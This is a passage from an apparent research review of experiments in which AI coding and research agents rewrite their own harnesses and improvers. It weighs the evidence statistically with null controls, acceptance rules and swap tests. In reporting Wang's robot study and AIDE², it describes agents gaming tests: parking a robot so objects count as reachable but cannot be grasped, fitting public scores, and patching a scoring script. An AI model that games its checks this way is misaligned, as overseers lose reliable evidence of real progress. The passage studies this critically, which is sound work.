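The contrast is starker in *RRSI* (2026), a study of loops that rewrite an agent's harness while the model's weights stay fixed. RRSI regularises the loop by restraining how the improver proposes changes and how the loop selects them, to discourage changes that fit only the development tasks. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran the loop without these restraints. They report that this version reached the highest development score of any method, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on tasks of a different kind, within a point of the unevolved harness.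 The Mendel Gödel Machine, a loop that rewrites a coding agent, shows a milder form of the same gap.

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), coding agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's skills for 123 rounds. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents kept producing changes that passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

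Several faults in the tests contributed to the appearance of growth. One evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agent's approach skill came to park the robot so that objects lay exactly on the surface of that sphere, where they counted as reachable but the arm couldn't grasp them. Roughly 55 changes passed, about two dozen of them only because they fixed failures the agent had already seen. When Wang repeated trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences did not recur.

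Some changes were genuine improvements that made no difference to the task. The fridge task takes about fifteen steps, and an improvement to one step raises overall success by

(chance of reaching the step) × (improvement in the step) × (chance of completing the rest).

If the robot reaches a step in 10% of attempts and completes the remaining steps 20% of the time, raising that step's success rate by 30 percentage points raises the success rate for the whole task by 0.6 points. In round 118, a better grasping skill won repeated comparisons on scenes the agent had not seen, but the robot completed no tasks in the remaining five rounds. Counting accepted changes would have shown steady growth throughout.

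Wang's account shows that a loop can pass demanding tests of its parts for weeks without making progress on the task it was built for. It cannot establish how much each fault mattered, because it covers one long run without a control, during which people repaired the testing software 113 times.

### What the remedies can establish

The protected tests of an audit can establish that the final system is better than the first, but not where the improvement came from.

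A null control can help estimate how much of a loop's apparent growth is spurious. Researchers run the same loop on the same budget, but shuffle the feedback or supply changes that cannot help. If the changes cannot help, any rise in the development score is spurious and can be compared with the rise in the real run. Shuffled feedback is harder to interpret because a capable model may still propose good changes without useful feedback, so researchers have to audit the control run as well. Shuffling also stops the model from tailoring its changes to the development tasks, so the control run won't include any spurious growth that comes from tailoring.

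Wang and colleagues ran a related control, starting from their first-round model. Training it on new examples in fixed proportions, without feedback, raised the outside average by 2.34 points, while training it on examples chosen with feedback raised the average by 3.01. The feedback therefore accounted for at most 0.67 points of the second-round gain, less than the reported standard deviation of 1.40.

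Another approach is to make the loop less likely to accept false improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance rule, REUSE, for loops that test every candidate on the same evaluation set. Testing many candidates in a round favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds creates more opportunities for error. Standard statistical corrections handle both problems, but they do not account for later candidates depending on earlier results, which lets the evaluation set gradually shape the candidates it is supposed to test.

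REUSE deals with this by telling the improver only which candidate won, if any, and never the scores. The evaluation set can influence later candidates only through the record of decisions, and the number of possible records is finite. Before the tenth round, with eight candidates a round and two earlier acceptances, there are 36 ways to place the acceptances among nine rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, or 2,304 possible records. REUSE divides its permitted error over all such records, rounds and candidates. This guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that every change accepted during the run is a true improvement.

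The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluation set is a random sample of the intended tasks and had no influence on the system's development. A public benchmark that was in the model's training data would violate this assumption. The second is that the improver receives nothing except the decisions.

Sun and colleagues tested acceptance rules in a loop where a small language model adjusted a program that classifies types of forest. They ran the loop 30 times per rule, with 200 rounds per run and up to eight candidates per round. The figures below are for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. A false acceptance is an accepted candidate that brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

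| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Share false | True gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Population search | 14.3 | 89 | 21% | 6.72 |
| Separate test of each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| 5% error divided equally over all 1,600 possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 0% | 2.35 |
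| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 0% | 7.02 |

REUSE eliminated false acceptances without reducing the final gain, but the simplest rule achieved an equally large gain. Nearly a fifth of the changes that rule accepted were useless or harmful, but the real improvements outweighed them. Its development score overstated the total gain by only 0.43 points. False acceptances matter more to someone counting improvements or tracing which changes worked than to someone who only wants the final program. The count of false acceptances is approximate, because even with 50,000 examples a very small effect can be measured as having the wrong sign.

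These results come from one classification task with thousands of easily obtained test examples, and REUSE would be hard to use without that many. In the tenth-round example, with an overall error limit of 5% and half of each candidate's share used for the test itself, the test can allow a candidate only about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing by luck. To meet this one-in-a-billion limit on the coding assistant's sixty tasks, a new version would have to solve thirty tasks that the old one failed, without failing any that the old one solved.

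## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own harnesses. The experiments differ in how the loop chooses which version to develop and in whether researchers tested the final agent on tasks the loop never used.

### Two experiments of 2025

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system, SICA, in which one agent both solves tasks and rewrites itself. In each round, SICA tests the newest version, picks the best version so far, and has that version write the next one. "Best" means the highest utility,

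U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s),

where cost and time are per task and can't count for more than $10 and 300 seconds. A version can therefore win by becoming cheaper. Cutting the cost of a task from $2 to $1 is worth as much as 5 points of score.

The run lasted 15 rounds, cost about $7,000 and mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its test tasks included fifty from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects that people have checked are solvable. The sixteen scores on these tasks, in percent, were 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51. Only four rounds set a new record, and the score fell 17 points in round 13.

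With fifty tasks, a score in this range has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so many of the smaller changes in score may be noise. Luck cannot explain the whole 36-point rise, because fifteen useless changes in a null loop would raise a score of 17% by only about 9 points. Tailoring to the tasks is harder to rule out, because every set of tasks in the run was used to choose the next version, leaving none for an independent check.

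A second SICA run, on mathematics and science questions, brought little improvement, since a harness adds little where the model already does well without it. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets, while the full agent, which could consult o3-mini, averaged 76%. In many attempts the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine picks parent agents at random from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. Its main run raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% and cost about $22,000. A version that always picked the best agent, as SICA does, reached only 39.7%. The final agent's ancestors include versions from rounds 4 and 56 that scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

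Testing accounts for most of the cost. Zhang and colleagues limited this cost by testing each new agent on ten tasks first, then on sixty if it could still edit code, and on 200 only if it scored above 40% and ranked among the top two. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of testing one agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sixty SWE-bench tasks at $370. It estimates that a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine's method with newer models would cost about $13,000.

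A separate run used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages. Its results allow a partial check of whether the improvement extended beyond the fifty exercises that guided the loop. The score rose from 14% to 38% on those fifty and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, which includes them. If the starting and improved agents repeated their earlier results on the fifty, they solved about 14% and 29% of the other 175, a gain of 14 points rather than 24.

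Much of that gain seems to come from generally useful changes. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

Results with other language models are just as uneven. The SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count these gains as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but a difference of about three exercises in 225 is too small to support that.

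### AIDE² and its two loops

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. They work at Weco AI, which had developed its production research agent over two years of engineering. That agent proposed the changes and also served as the baseline to beat.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. The agent edits the program repeatedly and sees a public score after each attempt. It stops when it has spent a fixed sum, which covers both the language model's tokens and the cost of running the programs. It then hands in one version, and AIDE² scores that version on private data that the agent has never seen. The tasks are of three kinds: training models, writing heuristics for combinatorial problems, and improving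 the harnesses of other agents. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores,

g = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T,

where T is the number of tasks.

The outer loop of AIDE² treats the research agent itself as the program to improve. The improver reads earlier agents and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the current best agent. AIDE² runs the rewrite through the whole inner loop and keeps it only if its grade is higher.

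The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning by using more resources, and hidden grading prevents it from winning by fitting the public scores more closely. Hidden grading mattered because, across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that were graded and failed had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. But the private data are hidden only from the inner agent. The outer loop uses the grade to select rewrites, so the grade is a development signal rather than an audit.

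Weco's production agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite in the main run and did not itself change. The agents under test used Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted agent becomes the code that the next step edits. The accepted agents did none of the editing, however, so the run can show that the agents improved and that the improvements accumulated, but not that the agents became better at improving other agents. A separate test of whether they did was inconclusive.

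### Seven acceptances in 99 proposals

The main run made 99 proposals in eight days and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

The gaps between acceptances were 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, and the last 14 steps had none. Five acceptances came in the first 49 steps and two in the remaining 50. There is no sign that the loop was speeding up, but seven acceptances are too few to establish that it was slowing down.

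The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence about whether the loop improved anything. Srikanth and colleagues do not compare it with a null loop, in which every proposal is useless. As calculated earlier, a null loop with 99 proposals would accept 4.2 on average, and about one in nine such loops would accept seven or more, as this run did. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four, bringing the total to 13. If those runs were as long as the first, three null loops would accept 12.6 on average.

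Srikanth and colleagues do not report two numbers needed for an exact comparison. They describe the other runs as complete runs of the same protocol but do not give their lengths, and they do not say how many proposals were buggy and therefore received no grade. However, the number of proposals a null loop would be expected to accept changes slowly with the number graded. If half of the 99 proposals had been buggy, a null loop would still accept about 3.5.

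Despite this close match, the acceptances could still reflect real improvements. In a null loop, every proposal is exactly as good as the agent it challenges, but many of AIDE²'s proposals were much worse. One, which had a model judge candidate programs in pairs, scored 0.090 below the current best. A loop that produced only useless and harmful changes would therefore accept fewer than 4.2 proposals.

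The size of the rise is more informative, because it seems too large for selection alone to explain. Selection alone would add 0.075 over 99 proposals only if the random error in a single grade had a standard deviation of 0.030. Srikanth and colleagues label differences of up to 0.007 as noise but not a difference of 0.021, which suggests that the standard deviation is below 0.030.

Another weakness of the grade is that some of its rise may come from a patch and not from better research. One task's scoring script failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this.

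### Results outside the loop

The audit uses four benchmarks that never influenced the loop. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains tasks in research code. The WeatherBench 2 task is to improve a physics-based forecasting model and is unlike any of the loop's own tasks. The figures after ± are standard errors.

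| Benchmark | Initial agent | Step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, 10 tasks | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, 22 tasks | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench, 18 tasks | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, 1 task | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

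The final agent does better than the initial one on all four benchmarks, and on the first three the difference is more than three times its standard error. If all seven rewrites had been accepted by luck, it would on average have done no better. The evidence that AIDE² improved its agent is therefore these gains rather than the number of accepted rewrites.

The final agent clearly beats the human-engineered agent only on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent did no better than the initial one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference between the two is within the margin of error. On the weather task, both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement in all three of their runs, while the initial and human-engineered agents each found a comparable one at most once. This is a large difference in reliability, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent.

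Matching two years of engineering in eight days is still a notable result, but it relied on that earlier work, because the human-engineered agent wrote the rewrites.

The gains partly carry over to other language models. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the final agent, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 in the initial agent. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, where the initial and final agents' scores with Fable 5 were within one standard error of each other.

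### What the final agent does differently

The initial agent always worked on its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. The final agent assigns each draft one of five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. It usually chooses a strategy with UCB1, a standard rule that adds a bonus to each strategy's average result and shrinks the bonus as the strategy is used more. In 30% of steps it draws a strategy at random, favouring those with the best scores. Every five steps it also continues its best program under a different strategy, which changes the approach without losing the solution.

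The second major change concerns memory. The initial agent copied the full record of earlier attempts into its prompts, and five of its 54 FML-Bench runs ended because the prompt grew too long for the model to read. The final agent uses a short summary, which also includes at most three recurring error messages if at least 15% of attempts have failed. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Under a fixed budget, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts, so some of the gain in research efficiency comes from using fewer tokens.

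Other additions had less effect. One rule penalises programs with suspiciously high scores, but it never changed which program the agent chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks. Selection tests a whole rewrite at once, so a useless component can survive alongside a useful one. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the final agent drive its performance.

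### Learning from comparisons

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents more evidence to use when they rewrite themselves. In earlier systems, an agent usually rewrites itself after reading the record of one failed attempt, and that failure could have many causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare two attempts by the same agent on different tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare attempts at the same task by agents from different branches of the archive to find what a failing agent lacks.

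Suppose that a task depends on eight parts of the harness and one is faulty. An improver that picks a part at random is right one time in eight. If a comparison rules out five sound parts, it is right one time in three. Liu and colleagues formalise this as

p = s × (share of suspected parts that are faulty),

where p is the chance that an edit fixes a fault and s is the chance of repairing a faulty part once the improver has picked it. In their simulations, the advantage disappeared when comparisons did not raise p.

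The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, with 200 task attempts and 24 rewrites per run. The baseline was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that chooses which agents to develop based on how well their descendants perform. The two held-out rows give results for agents that evolved on Polyglot.

| Benchmark | Role | Initial agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
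|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | Guided the loop | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | Guided the loop | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Held out | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Held out | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The agent gained 42.4 points on Polyglot but only 10.0 and 13.3 on the held-out benchmarks. Different starting scores do not explain the gap, because the held-out gains are still only a fifth to a quarter as large when measured in log-odds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 27.1 points on Polyglot but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, so a large gain on the development benchmark does not guarantee a gain on others.

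The held-out gains are encouraging but uncertain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of sixty tasks, where a 10-point difference is six tasks. If the two agents' results are independent, each gain is about one and a half standard errors from zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

Control runs of the Mendel Gödel Machine suggest how much chance may affect scores. Without comparisons between branches, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes no comparisons of either kind.

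The two development runs also show that the growth rate depends strongly on the tasks. With the same model, the same eight graphics processors, and the same number of attempts and rewrites, the loop gained 42.4 points on Polyglot in 40 hours (about 1.06 points per hour) and 10.0 points on SWE-bench in 96 hours (about 0.10 points per hour).

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists SWE-bench scores of 53% for SICA, 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, but the task subsets and language models differ. The Mendel Gödel Machine's initial agent scored 68.3% before any rewriting, well above the final scores of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both from 2025.

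### Rewriting the search during a single task

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent, also called Organon, modify itself while working on a single problem. The agent gets up to 100 attempts at a task such as speeding up a kernel or packing circles into a square. Between batches of attempts, it can revise its tools, its memory, its instructions to helper agents, how it selects earlier programs to build on, and its procedure for revising itself. The task's scorer and the number of attempts allowed stay fixed.

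On 21 tasks, Organon first revised itself after a median of four attempts, and it made a median of 11 revisions per run. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. This is weak evidence that the revisions caused the improvement, because a system that improved steadily without ever revising itself would make 96% of its progress after the fourth of 100 attempts.

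The differences between tasks are more informative.

| Task | Starting program | Best before first revision | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm kernel, speed-up | 0.99× | 0.99× after 8 attempts | 19.35× |
| VGG16 kernel, speed-up | 0.97× | 1.58× after 4 attempts | 3.29× |
| Circle packing, sum of radii | 0.960 | 2.615 after 8 attempts | 2.635 |

On LayerNorm, Organon traced seven of its first eight failures to one rule in the testing code about how a program imports a library. After accounting for this rule, it produced a kernel nearly 16 times as fast as the baseline. On circle packing, ordinary attempts had already closed most of the gap, so revisions helped only to get past a plateau. After 17 attempts with almost no progress, Organon began giving its helpers the best arrangement as checked data, and the record rose again. Self-modification seems to help most when many attempts fail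 for the same reason and the agent can find that reason.

Revisions can also do damage. On one task, Organon added a rule for choosing which programs to keep, but the rule ranked them in reverse order, so it kept the five weakest until the agent found the error. Organon withdrew or reversed earlier revisions on 12 of the 21 tasks.

On ALE-Bench, Organon's final programs averaged 2478.6 on private test cases, compared with 2056.3 for the best of three other search systems using the same model and maximum number of attempts. The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-modification, because those systems also differ from Organon in other ways. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task and caution that progress after a revision does not prove that the revision caused it. Organon also carries nothing from one task to the next, including any improvements to its methods.

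### The shapes of the curves

SICA and AIDE² allow a rough comparison of early and late growth.

| Run and measure | Earlier part | Later part |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, best SWE-bench score so far | +21 points (rounds 1–7) | +15 points (rounds 8–15) |
| AIDE², ALE-Bench | +177 (to step 47) | +77 (steps 48–85) |
| AIDE², MLE-Bench | +0.052 | −0.008 |
| AIDE², FML-Bench | +4.7 | +0.2 |
| AIDE², WeatherBench 2 | +0.536 | −0.005 |

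Progress did not speed up on any of these measures. AIDE² made nearly all its progress on three of the four outside benchmarks by step 47, and the two changes accepted later brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, was still finding better agents after round 56 of 80. Organon's records often went unchanged for long stretches and then jumped. On one geometry problem, the record stood for 35 attempts until Organon changed how it allotted computing time.

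A curve of the best score so far cannot fall, so it looks smoother than the search that produced it. SICA's full series, which includes a drop to 27% in round 13, better shows what a typical round achieved.

The starting point also affects the shape of the improvement curve. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave their first agent only two basic tools, and AIDE² began from a pared-down version of an older research agent. In early rounds, the agents could therefore add features that engineers already knew to be useful, such as an editor that changes single lines. A steep early rise partly reflects the absence of these features at the start.

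## Experiments that test whether the improver itself gets better

The coding loops show that an agent can rewrite itself into a better agent, but not that it has become better at rewriting agents. Because the improver and the solver, the part that does the tasks, change together during a run, a larger gain in a later round may come from a better improver or from a solver that has become easier to improve.

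### Two explanations for one run

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a solver that can be in state A or state B, both of which score zero. Any improver raises the score by an average of 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. In state A, for example, the solver might lack the tools that the tasks require. In state B, it might find most answers but write them in a format that the grader can't read, which one small repair would fix.

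If an early improver works on solver A and a later improver works on solver B, the measured gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8, even though the improvers are equally good. Comparing only solvers with equal scores would not reveal the mistake, because A and B both score zero.

The table compares this explanation with the opposite one, in which the later improver really is better and the state makes no difference.

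| Solver state | Improver | Does the run include this pair? | Gain if only the state matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | Later | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | Early | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | Later | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The explanations disagree only about pairs that never occur in the run.

To state this generally, let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on solver state s with a fixed budget. A later improver I′ is better than I at state s if

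g(s, I′) > g(s, I).

If the solver's state always determines which improver works on it, each state occurs with only one improver, so the data never contain both sides of the inequality. Chen and colleagues prove that a model in which the improver has no effect then fits the observations exactly as well as the true model. The proof holds for any number of runs from any starting points, so more runs would give more precise estimates of the gains but would not show what caused them.

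Real loops are less rigid than the case in the proof, because chance can lead two runs to the same solver with different improvers. Such runs provide some of the missing information. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits still comes close to that case.

### Swap tests and frozen improvers

A swap test supplies the missing pairs by giving the earlier and later improvers copies of one starting system and the same budget. The copies must differ only in the improver. The result applies only to that starting system, so a broader claim requires averaging over several starting systems chosen in advance.

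An evolving-versus-frozen comparison uses two full runs from the same start, one in which the improver may change and one in which it stays fixed. After the first round, the runs usually contain different solvers, so the difference in final scores reflects both the improvers' skill and the solvers they had to work on. The comparison measures whether letting the improver change over a whole run leads to a better final score, which is what someone who only wants the best final system needs to know.

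The two tests can give different results. An evolving run might win because one early change happened to produce a solver that was easy to improve, even if its last improver would do no better than the first in a swap test. It might also lose because it used half its rounds to rewrite the improver, even if the resulting improver would easily win a swap test.

### STOP and MetaRSI

STOP, the 2024 system that optimizes its own improver, provided an early swap test. Its developers tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. Chen and colleagues report that the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A loop's success in producing a better improver can therefore depend on its language model, so a positive result with one model is weak evidence about another.

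In a test of MetaRSI, a 2026 system that also updates its own improver, the original improver worked on one copy of a released system and the updated improver worked on another, with the same budget and sealed data. Chen and colleagues report that the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The updated improver gained about 47% more from the same start, which is direct evidence that it was better. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the gains vary when the same improver repeats the work.

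MASS also provides a swap test, in which the original model and the model after one generation of training each optimized workflows for the same tasks. The later model did better. In Sivia, a system that learns to draw, a learned updater outperformed the initial one when both started from the same skill.

Comparing one earlier improver with one later improver can't show compounding. RSIFlow comes closer, because its developers applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial agent. The evolved improvers performed better, but Chen and colleagues found no statement that all the improvers had equal budgets.

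### AIDE²'s ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call their swap test an ignition test. They reason that self-improvement can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones only if the agents it discovers run the improvement loop better than the agent that discovered them.

In the main run of AIDE², Weco's human-engineered agent proposed every rewrite. The ignition test used six runs of 50 steps, each of which began by rewriting the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run. That agent proposed the rewrites in three of the runs, and the human-engineered agent proposed them in the other three.

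Runs driven by the step-47 agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those driven by the human-engineered agent at 0.782. The average for the step-47 agent's runs reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent's. Srikanth and colleagues judge the result inconclusive on both final performance and speed, and say only that the step-47 agent showed no obvious loss of ability as the improver.

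The final grades are a poor measure of the difference between the improvers. They are development scores, and 50 useless proposals in a null loop would raise such a score by about 2.3 standard errors, whichever agent wrote them. Both groups may also have had no room left to improve on these tasks. The main run made another 52 proposals after step 47, with the human-engineered agent as improver, and ended with almost the same grade, 0.778.

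If the scores were approaching a common ceiling, the difference in speed would be more informative than the difference in final scores. But each group had only three runs, so one early acceptance can move the average curve by many steps.

A decisive test would be expensive. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the true difference between the improvers. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If d is as large as s, each group needs about 16 runs. At the main run's pace of 99 proposals in eight days, 50 steps take about four days, so 32 runs would take about 130 days of running time, though many could run in parallel. Each final agent would then need an audit on outside benchmarks.

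The test also doesn't measure how much the agent's ability as an improver changed during the run, because it compares the step-47 agent with a human-engineered agent that is not its ancestor. The step-47 agent descends from a pared-down version of an older research agent, and it may be a much better improver than that version even though it roughly matched the human-engineered agent. To measure that change, researchers would have to use the pared-down agent as the improver in one of the groups.

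### Hyperagents with a frozen improver

The revised version of *Hyperagents*, dated November 2026, provides the most extensive evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of their system five times and report medians with 95% confidence intervals. In the frozen version, the original improver wrote every modification.

Each run lasted 100 rounds and covered both paper review (predicting conference decisions) and robot reward design. In the robot task, the agent wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The development task was to make the robot walk forward. The hidden test was to make it raise its torso as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

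| Version | Paper review, test score | Robot rewards, test score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, improver may change | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Letting the improver change clearly helped on both tasks. On the robot reward task, the version with a frozen improver still achieved about half the gain, so part of the progress did not depend on changing the improver.

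The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder comparison. It generates its instructions for self-modification through a fixed procedure, which Zhang and colleagues adapted by hand to the two tasks. Hyperagents had higher medians than this system, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Much of the advantage over the frozen version may therefore come from how basic the original improver was. Its prompt was a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase. Results on the Polyglot programming exercises fit this explanation. Hyperagents gained 18.3 points on the full benchmark, about as much as the 16.5 gained by the standard Darwin Gödel Machine, whose procedure was designed for coding.

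### Moving an evolved improver to a new task

To measure improvers more directly, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k. An improver M starts from a task agent A and generates up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed throughout. The measure is

improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A.

In the paper's results, a separate validation set determines which new agent is best. The formal definition in the appendix instead takes the highest score on the evaluation tasks. If those were the test tasks, this would reward luck. For example, if fifty agents each had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors on a hundred test tasks, luck alone would raise the highest score about 11 points above that accuracy.

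The test used a task that was not used in the earlier runs. The agent reads a problem at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines. It then assigns one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent. They chose it for the quality of its descendants instead of its own score, using

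growth score of i = average over descendants j of (score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of modifications between i and j. A descendant that scores 0.20 higher after two modifications contributes 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.072 to the average. The discount favours agents whose descendants improve quickly, since later gains owe more to the agents in between.

The median improvement after 50 rounds of mathematics grading was 0.630 (0.540–0.630) with the evolved hyperagents and 0.0 (0.0–0.130) with the initial one. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.0 (0.0–0.010) in the same test. Their progress on earlier tasks had relied on instructions that people wrote for those tasks.

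The evolved hyperagents had acquired general tools for managing a search. One kept a record of scores that showed whether recent changes were helping. Another stored written conclusions from earlier rounds. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, version 64 was more balanced, and a later version should combine the two. These tools are useful for almost any task, which may explain why they carried over to mathematics grading.

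### Scores that start at zero

The graders improved less than the rise from 0.0 to 0.630 suggests. As in paper review, the initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its language model could not do the task.

ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader made up of a long human-written prompt and some code that extracts the grade, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks. The evolved improvers therefore produced graders slightly worse than an existing one. This result is still useful, but it is less impressive than a gain of 0.630 sounds.

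The format problem does not invalidate the comparison, since the initial improver faced it too and failed to overcome it in most runs. Repairing the format is part of an improver's job. It does make the difference between improvers hard to interpret, because an all-or-nothing obstacle magnifies small differences in skill. If an improver has probability q of repairing the format in any one round, its chance of doing so within 50 rounds is

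1 − (1 − q)^50.

This is 39% for q = 1% and 92% for q = 5%. The first improver would have a median gain near zero and the second a large one, although their values of q differ by only four percentage points per round.

The same problem may have affected the earlier comparison with the frozen improver. An agent that failed a short initial check on either kind of task received zero on all the remaining tasks of both kinds. So an agent that wrote good reward functions but unreadable review verdicts would also have lost credit for its robot work.

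Gains are smaller when the starting solver's format already works. Zhang and colleagues gave an evolved improver ProofAutoGrader as its starting solver and ran the loop for 200 rounds. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and the score on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in development, rose from 0.561 to 0.601. They report no matching run with the initial improver, so these gains do not show that the evolved improver was better. A swap test starting from ProofAutoGrader, or from the initial solver with its format repaired, would remove the main uncertainty.

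### Separating the solver from the improver

The original transfer test had a second weakness because it moved the whole hyperagent. The evolved improver started from an evolved solver and the initial improver from the initial solver, like the two pairs included in the run in the A and B example. Chen and colleagues, whose analysis predates the revision, therefore did not count it as a swap test.

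The revised paper adds the two missing combinations. Zhang and colleagues traced the code changes that had produced each evolved hyperagent and removed either the solver changes or the improver changes. They then ran each combination for 50 rounds, keeping the improver fixed by restoring its starting version every round.

| Starting solver | Improver | Improvement@50 in the five runs, sorted | Median |
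|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, with the same solver and number of rounds but different improvers. Every run with an evolved improver beat every run with the initial one. If the improver made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 252. The five evolved improvers came from five separate runs, so the result does not depend on one lucky run.

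The evolved improver achieved nearly the same gain from either solver, which largely answers the objection that the solver might have caused the benefit. The evolved solver may have helped the initial improver somewhat, since one run gained 0.56, but three of the five runs gained 0.10 or less.

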